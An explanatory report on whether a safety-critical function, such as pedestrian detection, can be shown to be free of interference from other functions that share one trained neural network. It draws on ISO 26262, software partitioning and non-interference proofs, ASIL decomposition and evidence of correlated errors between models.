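# Can safety-critical functions be isolated inside a single learned model?

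## What would it mean to isolate a safety function inside one model?

A safety-critical function is a task whose failure can injure or kill, such as detecting a pedestrian so that a car brakes in time. It often shares a computer with less important functions, such as a parking aid. Engineers accept this when they can show that the less important program cannot disturb the safety-critical one. They call this a mixed-criticality system, and they usually prevent interference by partitioning, which confines each program to its own memory, processor time and communication channels.

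With machine learning, two functions that used to be separate programs may now be two outputs of one trained neural network. An ordinary network has no memory region or block of code that belongs to one output alone. Whether engineers can still argue that one function does not disturb the other depends on how the network computes and learns.

### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A camera image, for example, enters as a list of pixel brightness values. The network multiplies these values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each round of this calculation is called a layer. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into f(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and f is the non-linear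 step. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's activations, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for "pedestrian here" at each position in the image. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with every image.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values, runs the network on examples and measures its error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Every weight takes a small step the other way:

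new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. The procedure repeats over many examples. In ordinary training, every step can change any of the weights, and no one assigns a weight to a particular function.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers communicate in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original input vector and the results added by all earlier layers. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

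In principle, two parts of the model can share such a channel without interacting, by writing to different subspaces (sets of directions that do not overlap). Elhage and colleagues measure the direct link between an earlier and a later layer by multiplying the earlier layer's write matrix by the later layer's read matrix. If the product is zero, the later layer picks up nothing directly from the earlier one. But the design does not force the product to be zero. Any layer may read any direction, and whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. This simplified picture also leaves out rescaling. Transformers normally rescale the stream before a layer reads it, and the scale depends on the whole vector, so a large value in one subspace changes how strongly the layer reads all the others.

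### Why one network does several jobs

Developers share one model among several tasks mostly because it takes less computation. At *Tesla AI Day 2021*, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the vision team for Tesla's driver assistance, recalled that the team first wanted to detect cars, then traffic lights, then lanes, and soon many other things. A complete network for each would have meant "a lot of backbones in the car". The team settled on one backbone, the layers that all the tasks share, with a small head on top for each task. The car runs the computationally heavy backbone once per image, and every head uses the result.

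This layout is still common. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists a shared backbone with task-specific heads among the main patterns for perception. *AurigaNet* (2026) uses a single encoder with three heads, for drivable road area, traffic objects and lanes. Some developers also expect the tasks to help one another. *Multitask Network for Joint Object Detection, Semantic Segmentation and Human Pose Estimation* (2022), which presents a system for monitoring vehicle occupants, describes a "symbiosis" between tasks that share features deep into the network.

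Sharing part of a network between tasks can have little effect on accuracy. The parking system in *FisheyeMultiNet* (2019) has one encoder and three decoders, which this report calls heads. The joint network scored 0.9514 on marking out the road, 0.7016 on detecting vehicles and 0.5532 on spotting dirt on the lens, compared with 0.9574, 0.6910 and 0.5581 for separate networks. It performed about as well with a fraction of the computation. But these scores are averages over a test set, so they don't show whether the joint network misses the same vehicles as the separate one.

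A similar but simpler network will serve as the running example from here on. It has one backbone and two heads. One head detects pedestrians for emergency braking, which is critical. The other finds parking spaces, which is a comfort. The usual way to train it is to add the two losses:

L = L_ped + λ · L_park

The number λ sets how much the parking loss counts. A weight in the pedestrian head has no effect on the parking loss, so only pedestrian errors change it. A weight in the backbone affects both losses, so each update to it is based on the combined gradient ∂L_ped/∂w + λ · ∂L_park/∂w. The pedestrian head then learns to use the resulting features. Parking data therefore affects the braking function even though no parking image directly adjusts the pedestrian head.

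The boundary is less clear in newer systems. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a single large network now takes in camera images and produces the next driving action. Object detection is now an auxiliary output, useful for training and debugging, so braking may not depend on a pedestrian head at all. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the opposing view of Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one decoder in its own foundation model predicts what other road users will do, draws maps, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the result. Both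 companies therefore let many functions share one model, but they disagree about where the check belongs.

A language model is the extreme case. It must use the same weights to answer a question about fertiliser and to refuse when someone asks how to turn it into a bomb. It produces both replies word by word through the same output, and the usual design has no separate head for refusals.

### What is at stake

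ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades the rigour it requires by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that when several software components share a control unit, developers must build all of them to the highest ASIL that any of them needs, unless they can put the components in partitions that do not interfere with each other. Other industries follow the same rule. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes it for mixed-criticality systems in general, where safety functions on one platform are treated as belonging to the highest level until someone demonstrates their independence.

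The German manufacturers' association ZVEI, in *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), compares software of mixed quality to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Developers can legitimately build every component to the highest quality level, which spares them the work of partitioning. However, this increases the effort for every harmless component and makes it hard to use software from outside suppliers. It also only makes errors less likely and does not stop an error in one part from spreading to another.

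Under the default, the parking head, the backbone and the parking data in the running example all inherit the level that emergency braking requires. Meeting that level would be expensive for ordinary code, and for a trained network it is not even clear what would satisfy an assessor. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), observe that training examples take the place of a written specification, that formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, and that verification therefore has to rely on testing. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, which is a problem even for a model with only one function.

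Suppose the parking team collects new images from underground garages and retrains the network. The backbone weights change, so the braking tests have to be repeated, because the old ones were run on a network that is no longer in the car. The developers can't simply stop retraining, either. The National Academies treat a continuing loop of new data and retraining as a requirement for systems that meet novel situations on the road. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that training can give a different result even on the same data. Two results may behave alike but differ widely in structure, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

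Karpathy's team at Tesla had a partial remedy. For most updates, the engineers froze the backbone, stored its output and trained only the heads. This protects the other tasks. In the running example, the pedestrian score depends only on the image, the backbone and the pedestrian head, so changing the parking head cannot alter it while the backbone is frozen. Karpathy said the team therefore did not have to revalidate the other tasks, "which can be expensive". But the parking team cannot improve the features it relies on during the freeze, and Tesla's freeze was temporary. "Once in a while", Karpathy said, the team trained everything jointly again. Each joint run can change the output of every head, so all the tasks need to be revalidated.

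### Located, removable, undisturbed

Someone who studies the inside of the network can make three different claims about the pedestrian function, which are easy to confuse. The function is *located* if someone can identify the weights or activations that carry it. It is *removable* if switching those parts off destroys pedestrian detection but leaves parking intact. Safety engineers consider it isolated only if it is *undisturbed*, meaning that no fault or change in the parking function can make pedestrian detection unsafe.

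An invented example shows how much they differ. In it, the backbone produces two activations, u and v. u is 1 when a pedestrian is in view and 0 otherwise. v measures free space at the kerb and lies between 0 and 1 in every test image. The parking head outputs v. The pedestrian head outputs p = u − 0.3v, and the car brakes when p exceeds 0.5. Training could easily produce the −0.3v term if pedestrians seldom stood beside empty parking spaces in the training images. Learned shortcuts of this kind do occur. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

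The network makes no errors on the test images, where p is at least 0.7 when a pedestrian is in view and never above zero otherwise. The pedestrian function is located in u, and setting u to zero removes it, ending all braking for pedestrians while leaving the parking output unchanged. But when the car drives past a huge empty lot, v reaches 2. If a pedestrian then steps out, p is only 0.4 and the car does not brake.

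That failure is run-time interference, because an input that matters only for parking changed the braking output while the network was running. Training-time interference can also cause it. Suppose a retrained backbone doubles v on every image and the parking head learns to halve it. Parking results stay exactly the same, so the parking team notices nothing wrong. But if the pedestrian head has not changed, the car now fails to brake on ordinary streets wherever the old v was above about 0.83. Repeating the pedestrian tests would probably catch this, but isolation was supposed to make repeating them unnecessary.

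A function's location in the network can also change when the model is retrained. Salay and colleagues accept that one might extract units with distinct functions from a trained network, but they argue that these units are no substitute for software components, because the structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily when the training set changes slightly. A map of the pedestrian function therefore applies to only one set of weights and has to be redone after the next joint training run.

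The claims also need different evidence. Finding u takes a good set of images, and removing it takes an experiment. The "undisturbed" claim covers every image the car may encounter and every fault or permitted change on the parking side, including those nobody has thought of. Passing tests cannot establish this without a further argument for why the untested cases behave the same way.

ISO 26262 allows parking to move the pedestrian score, within limits. The standard asks for freedom from interference, which, as *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* from the certification company exida stresses, rules out only failures that spread from one element to another and lead to the violation of a safety goal. Parking may pull p from 1 down to 0.7, because the car still brakes, but not down to 0.4. Computer security has a stricter notion, non-interference, under which the parking side could not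 shift p at all except through channels the designers have declared. A learned model might meet the ISO requirement and fail this stricter one. But to rely on the ISO tolerance, an engineer needs a bound on how far parking can push p. In the invented network, that means a limit on v, which training did not supply.

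## How do engineers show that one program cannot disturb another?

### One computer for several functions

Airliners traditionally carried a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system. The computers exchanged readings and commands but shared little else, so a fault in one seldom spread to another. This design required a lot of hardware. John Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) reports that the major functions of a large airliner could need as many as fifty processors in total. Separation also made some functions work worse. The autothrottle controls engine thrust and the autopilot controls the pitch angle, and a change in one affects the other. Without a common controller, the two kept disturbing each other, especially in turbulence.

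Designers therefore began to run several functions on one computer. A faulty program could now monopolise the processor or overwrite another program's memory. Rushby mentions the Phobos 1 space probe, which failed when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Rushby proposed a "gold standard": a shared computer should stop faults from spreading between functions as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and wires. This standard covers only the hazards that sharing adds. If the processor breaks, all the functions on it fail from a common cause, and only duplicate hardware helps.

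Rushby added a second version of the standard because engineers cannot test software on an imaginary computer. This version requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. Engineers can then test a braking program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty, and the results stay valid whatever software is loaded into those partitions later. In the running example, the old braking tests are no longer valid whenever the parking team retrains the shared network.

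### Memory, time and messages

Partitioning starts with separating the programs' memory. Most processors contain a memory management unit, a circuit that checks or translates every address a program uses. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, fills in a table of the addresses that each partition may read and write. If the parking program uses any other address, the hardware blocks the access and returns control to the kernel. The program cannot edit the table, because the processor allows that only in a privileged mode reserved for the kernel. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the processor's registers, loads those of the next partition and changes the table. Some devices write to memory directly and bypass the unit, so designers have to limit the addresses those devices can reach.

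The kernel sets a timer before it starts a partition and takes the processor back when the time is up, because memory protection cannot stop a program that runs forever. In the simplest scheme, each partition gets a fixed slot, such as 20 milliseconds in every 100. ARINC 653, the avionics standard for the interface between applications and a partitioning operating system, uses this scheme. A "major frame" of fixed length repeats continuously, and each partition has set windows within it. This schedule is predictable, but it can delay urgent work. If the braking program has a single 20-millisecond window in each 100-millisecond frame, an image that arrives just after the window closes waits 80 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.1 metres.

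Even when programs run in fixed time slots, one program can lose a little time to another's devices. If a parking sensor sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, during the braking program's slot, the kernel uses part of that slot to record it. Rushby proposes either blocking such interrupts until the parking program's slot or having the parking program check for new data itself.

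Programs still have to exchange data. Rushby recommends giving each pair of partitions its own buffer, which the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. If two senders shared a buffer, one could overwrite the other's data. With fixed slots, a program that requests something from another partition also does not wait for the reply, since a faulty partition might not send one. Unchecked channels can be disastrous. Rushby attributes the failure of the Clementine spacecraft to a software fault that put garbage on an unchecked bus, where an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

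Cars now have the same problem. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, describe braking and steering at ASIL D, perception at ASIL B and infotainment at QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, all on shared hardware. ISO 26262 divides the ways in which one piece of software can interfere with another into three kinds:

| Kind of interference | Typical faults | Usual counter-measures |
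|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | A program blocks the processor, overruns its time or waits for ever | Fixed time slots, watchdog timers, checks on the order of program steps |
| Memory | A program overwrites another's data or overflows its own stack | Memory protection, checksums, second copies of important data |
| Exchange of information | A message arrives late, twice, damaged, at the wrong address or not at all | Checksums, message counters, sender identifiers, time-outs |

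No counter-measure is sufficient alone. A watchdog timer, for example, restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting the timer. On the Magellan space probe, a runaway program got stuck in a loop that only reset the timer. Checking the order of program steps can catch a fault like that.

### Deleting the other program's actions

A table of known faults may omit some, so to rule out all interference, engineers need a definition that does not depend on how the interference happens. They can use non-interference, a strict notion from computer security that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated it for a machine with a state, where each action belongs to one program, changes the state and returns an output.

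Take any sequence of actions α by the braking and parking programs. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with all the parking actions deleted, and let run(α) be the state that the machine reaches after α. Parking does not interfere with braking if, for every sequence α and every braking action a,

output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α)), a)

In other words, the braking program gets the same results whether or not the parking program ever did anything.

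The definition covers interference that memory protection does not prevent. Rushby's 1999 report has an example with file names, which also works for the two car programs. Suppose both programs store files in one file system that requires every name to be unique. The parking program creates a file called "log1". When the braking program later tries to create its own "log1", it gets an error. Neither program has touched the other's files or memory, but the file system violates non-interference because deleting the parking program's action from the history makes the error disappear.

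### Checking one step at a time

The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer found a way to reduce it to checks on single actions, called unwinding. The engineer first decides which parts of the machine's state the braking program can see. Two states z and z′ "look alike" to braking, written z ≈ z′, if those parts are equal. Rushby then proves that three conditions are enough:

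- **Output consistency.** If z ≈ z′, every braking action returns the same output in both states.
- **Step consistency.** If z ≈ z′, the two states still look alike after the same action in both.
- **Local respect.** A parking action leaves the state looking the same to braking as before.

This follows from comparing two copies of the machine that start in the same state. The first performs the full sequence and the second performs the purged one. When the next action belongs to braking, both copies perform it, and step consistency ensures that they still look alike to braking. When it belongs to parking, only the first copy performs it, and local respect ensures that this does not change how that copy looks to braking. The copies therefore look alike to braking after every step. Output consistency then guarantees that the next braking action returns the same output in both.

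The file system fails these checks whatever counts as visible to braking. If the list of used names is visible, the parking program changes something visible when it creates "log1", which violates local respect. If the list is not visible, two states can look the same to braking but give different outputs when braking creates its file, which violates output consistency. Rushby also proves the converse, that every machine satisfying this basic form of non-interference has some choice of views that passes all three checks.

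The unwinding conditions also show when memory protection is enough to keep one program from disturbing another. Rushby models the state as a set of named storage locations and lists which ones each program may observe and which it may alter. An action may change only locations its program may alter, and its output and any new value it stores must depend only on locations its program may observe. If parking may not alter any location that braking may observe, the unwinding conditions hold for braking. The engineer then has to verify only that the hardware and kernel enforce the lists.

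Non-interference does not fit safety perfectly. It can state only whether parking may affect braking, but a real parking program might legitimately send braking one message, such as the car's distance from the kerb. To permit only that message, the engineer has to model the message buffer as a third component. Parking may then affect the buffer, and the buffer may affect braking, but parking may not affect braking directly. The property is also stricter than safety requires. Rushby's 1999 report describes two programs that share a scratch area of memory but never rely on what they find there. A security engineer must forbid this sharing because one program could read the data the other left behind, but a safety engineer can allow it because a program that works correctly ignores that data.

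### A proof for a real kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that provides little more than memory protection, scheduling and messages. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, published a machine-checked proof in 2013 that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a version of non-interference. They first proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel. An earlier proof had already shown that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows, so the result carried over to the code.

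Their version allows a partition's contents to reveal that other partitions have run, since the fixed schedule reveals this anyway, but not what those partitions contain. If two states of the machine agree on the scheduler and on everything that may legitimately influence a given partition, that partition's contents must still be the same in both after any number of steps. A security engineer uses this condition to show that the parking partition's secrets cannot leak to the braking partition. For a safety engineer, the same condition means that nothing in the parking partition can alter the contents of the braking partition, except through permitted channels.

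Murray and colleagues again reduced the property to a condition on single steps. The proof ran to 27,756 lines and took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for the earlier proof. Almost half of those 51 person-months went into making the specification more definite. Where a specification leaves a choice open, the code might settle it by reading another partition's data, so the team had to remove every open choice that programs could observe.

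The work also exposed interference that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object, such as a message channel, only when the last access token for it disappears. The effect of deleting a token therefore depended on whether another partition held a copy. Murray and colleagues prevented this interference by requiring spare copies that no partition can delete.

The theorem holds only under certain assumptions, including a single processor, no devices that write to memory directly, and correct hardware, start-up code and compiler. Heiser (2026) notes that the compiler in use is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists one 32-bit Arm version whose proofs extend to the compiled program, but the proofs do not cover start-up or address translation for devices for any verified version. The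 Foundation has since announced that the isolation proof for 64-bit Arm is complete.

A bug in the seL4 kernel shows why a proof's assumptions matter. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, an outdated reference to a memory page could make the 32-bit Arm kernel perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. This would crash the whole system, including any safety-critical program on it. Verified versions also had the bug, because the proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct.

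### Caches and memory on multicore chips

The seL4 proof does not cover precise timing. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the parking program fills it, the braking program has to fetch its own data again from slower memory, so it produces the same answer later. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, points out that operating systems usually protect memory, but that a memory access alone changes the state of the cache. Work to verify protection against such timing effects in seL4 was still under way in June 2026.

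*fence.t.s* (2024) describes a processor instruction that prevents one program from affecting the next program on the same core through leftover state. The test ran two programs on an experimental version of seL4. The first pushed a chosen number of entries out of the cache, and the second then timed its own memory accesses. Normally the second program's access time depended on how many entries the first had pushed out. This dependence disappeared when the kernel executed the new instruction at each switch between programs.

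Isolation is harder to show on a chip with several cores, because two programs can run at the same time, with no switch between them, and compete for shared caches and the connection to main memory. The kernel can reserve parts of a shared cache for each program and limit each core's memory traffic. Engineers must still find an upper bound on the remaining delay and show that braking meets its deadline with that delay included. The kernel also needs further proof. *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (2024) explains that the original correctness proof essentially assumed one core, and supplies a proof for the lock that coordinates several.

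### The same property for a network

For two functions in one network, the critical output y_s is the result of a calculation F:

y_s = F(x_s, x_q; t_s, t_q)

Here x_s is the input that the critical function needs, and x_q is the input that matters only to the other function. The trained weights that belong to the two functions are t_s and t_q. Run-time non-interference requires that, for all values of these quantities,

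F(x_s, x_q; t_s, t_q) = F(x_s, x_q′; t_s, t_q′)

The critical output must stay the same when the other function's input or weights change. The weights could change because of a planned update or a memory fault.

Training needs its own condition, because t_s is itself the result of a calculation. Let T_s(D_s, D_q) be the critical weights that come out of training on the critical function's data D_s and the other function's data D_q, with the same starting values and random choices each time. Then the requirement is

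T_s(D_s, D_q) = T_s(D_s, D_q′)

for any other data set D_q′. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, give a similar definition for a security problem. A company wants to train a language model on all its code, but each employee may see only some of it. If two training sets agree on the code that an employee may see, they require the two resulting models to give that employee the same output for every query. This allows the weights to differ as long as the output does not, which would also be enough for braking. The authors built networks to satisfy their definition, and found that limiting each data set to its own group of weights was not sufficient. A learned router, which chooses the groups to use for each query, normally trains on all the data, so its choices can reveal the part that should stay hidden.

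The run-time and training-time conditions can each hold without the other. Suppose engineers train the pedestrian function alone, freeze it and then add a parking function that writes to the same residual stream. Parking data never influenced t_s, so the training-time condition holds. But the rescaling lets parking activations change how strongly the pedestrian layers read the stream, which breaks the run-time condition. The running example can have the opposite problem. If t_s includes the whole backbone and x_s is the whole image, the pedestrian score does not depend on the parking head, so the run-time condition holds. Joint training still breaks the training-time condition, because parking images shaped the backbone.

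Whether a network passes the run-time condition can depend on which function owns which weights. In the invented network from the previous section, the pedestrian head computes p = u − 0.3v, where v measures free space at the kerb. If the weights that compute v belong to parking, a change to them changes p, and the network fails the condition. If they belong to braking, the network passes, but the car still does not brake beside the huge empty lot, and the failure now counts as an ordinary error of the braking function. Engineers also cannot simply divide the camera image into x_s and x_q, because the same pixels may show both a free parking space and a pedestrian's legs.

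Training can also let one function disturb another through hidden channels. Developers often limit the length of the whole network's gradient to avoid overly large steps. Suppose the limit is 1, the pedestrian head's gradient has length 0.8, and parking errors add a gradient of length 6 in other parts of the network. The combined length is √(0.8² + 6²), or about 6.05, so the training program divides every gradient by 6.05. The pedestrian head's weights then change only about a sixth as much as they would have without the parking errors, even though those errors contribute nothing to the head's own gradient.

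### Where the software argument breaks down

Unwinding does have a counterpart in a network, with layers in place of actions. Divide the activations of each layer into a critical part a_s and another part a_q. The critical part of the next layer is then

f(W_ss · a_s + W_sq · a_q + b_s)

where W_ss holds the weights from critical to critical activations and W_sq holds those from the other part into the critical part. If W_sq is zero in every layer, and no rescaling mixes the two parts, the critical output depends only on x_s and t_s. The argument goes layer by layer, just as Rushby's goes action by action. Designers can build a network this way, but ordinary training has no reason to make W_sq exactly zero. In the invented network, it is the −0.3.

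The ISO standard lists three kinds of interference: timing, memory and the exchange of information. Timing causes the least trouble in an ordinary dense network, which performs the same multiplications whatever the image shows. Memory and the exchange of information are harder to deal with, because the argument engineers use for ordinary software relies on things that a trained network lacks.

Partitioning relies on a small trusted kernel that no application can bypass. The nearest equivalent for a network is the library that multiplies its matrices. Engineers could verify that library and run the entire network in a flawless seL4 partition, but the pedestrian score would still drop to 0.4 beside the empty lot, because the −0.3 is part of the calculation that the library correctly performs. Both functions are inside the same partition, where only the weights separate or connect them, and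 nobody wrote or reviewed those weights line by line.

The argument from memory protection also requires knowing which function owns each address. Each activation has an address, its position in a list, but training does not assign positions to functions. In a dense layer, every activation depends on all the activations in the previous layer. In Rushby's terms, braking observes every location and parking may alter every location, so an access list cannot separate them. A function may also use a direction that runs across many activations, which a rule about single positions cannot protect.

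Finally, a partitioned computer has few channels, and its designers declare them in advance. In a small example system described by Murray and colleagues, two partitions share one page of memory and one message channel. A dense layer that connects a thousand activations to another thousand has far more connections. If parking and braking were each assigned half of the activations on both sides, a quarter of a million weights would lead from parking to braking. None of these weights carries a sender's name, a time stamp or a permitted range.

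Engineers could add a range check to the invented network by hand, because there is only one link and they know what v means. If they limited v to values between 0 and 1, parking could lower p by at most 0.3, and a pedestrian with u = 1 would always score at least 0.7. This would give the kind of bound that ISO 26262 requires, though it would not satisfy strict non-interference.

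## What does ASIL decomposition demand, and can two parts of one network meet it?

### How a function gets its level

Developers assign an ASIL to each hazard by rating a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injury, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injury. Exposure runs from E1, a very rare situation, to E4, one that makes up a large part of ordinary driving. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not. The highest rating on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to QM. A hazard with severity S0 is always QM.

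Suppose the car in the running example drives itself through town with nobody watching the road. A missed pedestrian may die (S3), pedestrians are common there (E4) and no driver is ready to brake (C3), so pedestrian detection gets ASIL D. If the system only assisted an attentive driver, the controllability rating would improve and the level would drop. Failing to find a parking space injures nobody, so parking-space detection is QM.

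An ASIL applies to a function, not to the hardware that runs it. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the example of hardware that runs both cabin comfort, which is QM, and windscreen defrosting, which is not, because the driver has to see out. Two heads of one network can likewise have different levels, and ISO 26262 has two rules that might spare developers from building everything to the higher level.

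### Coexistence and decomposition

The coexistence rule applies to elements with different safety ratings, such as a pedestrian head at ASIL D next to a parking head at QM. Developers must show that no failure can spread from the lower-rated element to the higher-rated one and violate a safety requirement. As exida points out, the rule covers only that direction. It allows the pedestrian head to disturb the parking head, and it allows a single cause to stop both.

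ASIL decomposition is for two elements that do the same safety job. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows developers to replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each possibly at a lower level, if sufficiently independent elements carry them out. These are the permitted splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
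| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the original safety goal. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels in every split add up to the original level. Developers may split again, for example C(D) into B(D) and A(D).

Each of the two elements must meet the original requirement by itself. A camera system and a radar system could do this if each could detect the pedestrian and trigger the brakes in time without the other. The parking head cannot, because finding a parking space does not stop the car. A pedestrian head at D beside a parking head at QM is therefore a case of coexistence, not the split D(D) + QM(D). That split usually pairs an ordinary function with a safety mechanism that checks it, and the mechanism gets the higher level.

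| | Coexistence | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Pedestrian head (D) and parking head (QM) | Two pedestrian detectors, each B(D) |
| Same safety job? | No | Yes, and each must manage it alone |
| Developers must rule out | Failures that spread from the lower-rated element to the higher-rated one | Failures that spread in either direction, and failures of both from one cause |
| If they cannot | Both need the higher level | Both keep the original level |

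Coexistence could help a little in the running example, but only the small parking head can stay at QM. That head sends nothing back to the backbone, so ordinary partitioning can largely protect braking from it at run time. But the backbone still needs ASIL D, and so does the work of collecting and checking all its training images, because the pedestrian head depends on both.

To use decomposition inside the network, the developers would have to add a second pedestrian head and show that the two are independent.

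### Searching for shared causes

Engineers test a claim of independence with dependent failure analysis. Two failures are dependent if the chance of both is not the product of their separate chances. According to exida, this can happen only through a cascading failure, in which one element's failure makes the other fail, or a common-cause failure, in which one event makes both fail directly. The analyst looks for events of either kind and checks whether any could violate a safety goal. If none could, the elements are independent in the sense of the standard. The current edition, which ISO published in 2018, has an annex on identifying dependent failures.

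For two pedestrian heads on one backbone, the list of shared causes might start like this:

| Shared part | How both heads could fail | What would remove the link |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun hides the pedestrian | A second sensor of another kind |
| Backbone | Its output is the same with and without the pedestrian | A second backbone |
| Training images | They contain almost no wheelchair users at night | Images from a separate collection |
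| Labels | Annotators skipped people half hidden by parked cars | Separate instructions and annotators |
| Chip and software library | A wrong multiplication corrupts both results | Separate computers and libraries |

Running two copies of the same network would leave most of these links in place. According to the 2011 text, duplicating a device or program is generally not enough to lower the ASIL, because both copies contain the same design errors.

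Some of these rows also fall partly outside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, not how well a working system performs. A network that runs as trained but misses a wheelchair user has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers such shortcomings. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) therefore proposes extending dependent failure analysis to include them, along the whole chain from sensors to perception and decision algorithms. This extension is essential for a pair of learned detectors, because their most likely shared failure is to miss the same person while both are working normally.

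### What a small shared cause costs

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car has to brake for a pedestrian. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that stops both. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

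or about one in 10,000. The pair is a hundred times worse than the independent one, and nearly all its failures come from the shared tenth.

Making the channels more reliable helps less when they share causes of failure. If both became ten times as reliable, an independent pair would fail together a hundred times less often, but a pair that shares a tenth of its failures would improve only tenfold. To keep joint failures below two in a million, the developers would have to limit shared causes to about one in 1,000 of each channel's failures.

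This calculation shows why the standard requires independence before a level can be lowered. The splits in the standard do not come from such a calculation, because for software an ASIL prescribes a degree of rigour rather than a failure rate.

Independence is also hard to prove by testing. About 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that a channel fails less than once in 1,000. If developers may assume that two channels fail independently, they can test each one that much and multiply the failure rates to get a joint rate of one in a million. If they have to demonstrate that joint rate directly, they need about three million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable,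 and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to take it as given.

### Programs written separately

The classic test of the independence assumption used ordinary programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

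Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, this would have happened on only about 127 cases.

Some pairs were much worse. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of them. The second program failed on only 936 of the million cases, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect about one joint failure in every three such experiments.

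The shared faults did not come from the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. In a later study of the same faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to reduce them.

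The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundant programs are useless. A pair can still be more reliable than a single program, but less reliable than one would calculate by multiplying their failure probabilities. ASIL decomposition has the same weakness, because using separate teams does not by itself show that two elements are independent.

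### Models trained separately

Trained models also tend to share errors, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, given that both got it wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but so did accurate models that had neither in common.

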